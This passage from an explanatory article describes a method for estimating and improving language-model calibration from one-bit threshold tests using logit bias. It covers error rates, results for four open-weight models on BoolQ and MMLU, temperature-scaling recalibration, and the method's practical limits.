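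The estimate becomes accurate as the number of questions, $N$, grows, as long as the share of correct answers does not change too abruptly with the score. It improves slowly because more bins mean fewer questions per threshold, and the absolute values turn the resulting noise into an upward bias. The best guaranteed rate comes from increasing the number of bins in proportion to $N^{1/5}$, which makes the mean squared error at most a constant times $N^{-2/5}$. With exact scores, the corresponding rate is $N^{-2/3}$. If the errors follow these rates, halving the typical error takes 32 times as many questions with threshold tests and 8 times as many with exact scores.

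Both rates are upper limits on the error, and a better method might exist. In simulations with a perfectly calibrated model, the mean squared error of the one-bit estimate fell at almost exactly the guaranteed rate. With overconfident models, it fell faster, with rates between roughly $N^{-0.6}$ and $N^{-0.9}$.

### Tests on four models

Plaud and colleagues tested the method on the 3,270 validation questions of BoolQ and on MMLU. They turned each four-choice MMLU question into four true-or-false statements, one per option, which gave 56,168 items. The models answered A or B, and the researchers randomly varied which letter meant "true". This was necessary because swapping the letters changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral and 20 for Llama.

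They compared each method's result with the ECE from exact scores. These are the typical (root mean squared) errors:

| Model and dataset | ECE from exact scores | One threshold test | Stated confidence | One sampled answer | Eight sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, BoolQ | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.110 | 0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BoolQ | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.208 | 0.305 | 0.044 |
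| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 0.265 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.201 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BoolQ | 0.346 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 0.131 | 0.001 | 0.110 | 0.164 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.404 | 0.371 | 0.014 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.298 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.194 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.004 |

Among methods that use a single request per question, the threshold test was the most accurate in six of the eight cases. Both exceptions involve Qwen, whose probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, so one sampled answer is usually a good guess at the score. An evaluator who can make about five requests per question would do better to search for each hidden score directly, since four steps of that search brought the error below 0.04 in every case.

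The errors were generally smaller on MMLU, which has 17 times as many items as BoolQ. Many evaluations are much shorter than either dataset. If the error changes with the number of questions as it did for the overconfident models in the simulations, a 200-question test would have about two to three and a half times the error shown for BoolQ. For Llama, this error could be half as large as the calibration error itself. The Brier score is safer for short tests. Its typical error was below 0.007 for every model and dataset.

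### Recalibrating a model without seeing its scores

Threshold tests can also improve a model's calibration. Temperature scaling multiplies the log odds of every score by a number $\alpha$, which makes the scores less extreme if $\alpha$ is below 1. The usual choice of $\alpha$ minimizes log loss on questions with known answers. Because scaling preserves the order of the scores, a threshold test on the original score also shows whether the scaled score is above the scaled threshold. The evaluator can therefore estimate the log loss for every $\alpha$ from the same tests.

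Minimizing a direct version of this estimate can select an $\alpha$ that is far too small. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, every scaled score approaches 0.5 and the true log loss approaches $\ln 2$, or 0.693, but the estimate from any finite set of questions approaches zero. To fix this, Plaud and colleagues estimate only the difference from the log loss of a constant prediction of 0.5, then add $\ln 2$. This version is unbiased for every fixed $\alpha$ and has the right limit at zero, although they do not prove that the selected $\alpha$ converges to the best one.

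They fitted $\alpha$ on 1,024 questions and measured the log loss on others, repeating this with 100 random splits. On average, one threshold test per item achieved over 98 percent of the improvement possible with exact scores. Searching for each hidden score took five or six requests per item to reach a similar level. A developer can apply the fitted $\alpha$ by setting the API's temperature to $1/\alpha$, so an $\alpha$ of 0.5 means a temperature of 2.

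### Limits of threshold tests

The method requires questions with two possible answers, and Plaud and colleagues note that their way of estimating proper scores does not extend in the same general form to questions with more. Splitting a four-choice question into four true-or-false statements works, but it measures something different, because the four probabilities of "true" do not have to sum to 1 and a model can assign 0.9 to two of them.

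All the published results also come from open-weight models. After an initial check of 4,000 requests, the researchers calculated each test's outcome from the exact scores instead of sending a separate request. A commercial server might be less precise. Random variation barely changes the Brier score, but rounding could matter more. If a server adds the bias of 50 in BF16, logits near 20 become about 70, where neighboring values are 0.5 apart. This rounding could shift the effective score by up to 0.12, according to the bound for rounded logits. An evaluator could reduce the error by adding a smaller bias to both answers, as long as the model still writes only those answers.

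The greatest limit is access to logit bias, which OpenAI offers only on what its help page calls supported models. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that settings may differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. A third-party reference, *OpenAI Chat Completions*, lists logit bias, logprobs and custom temperature among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject. If that is right, threshold tests are often unavailable on the models where they are most needed, and evaluators of those models have to rely on repeated sampling.
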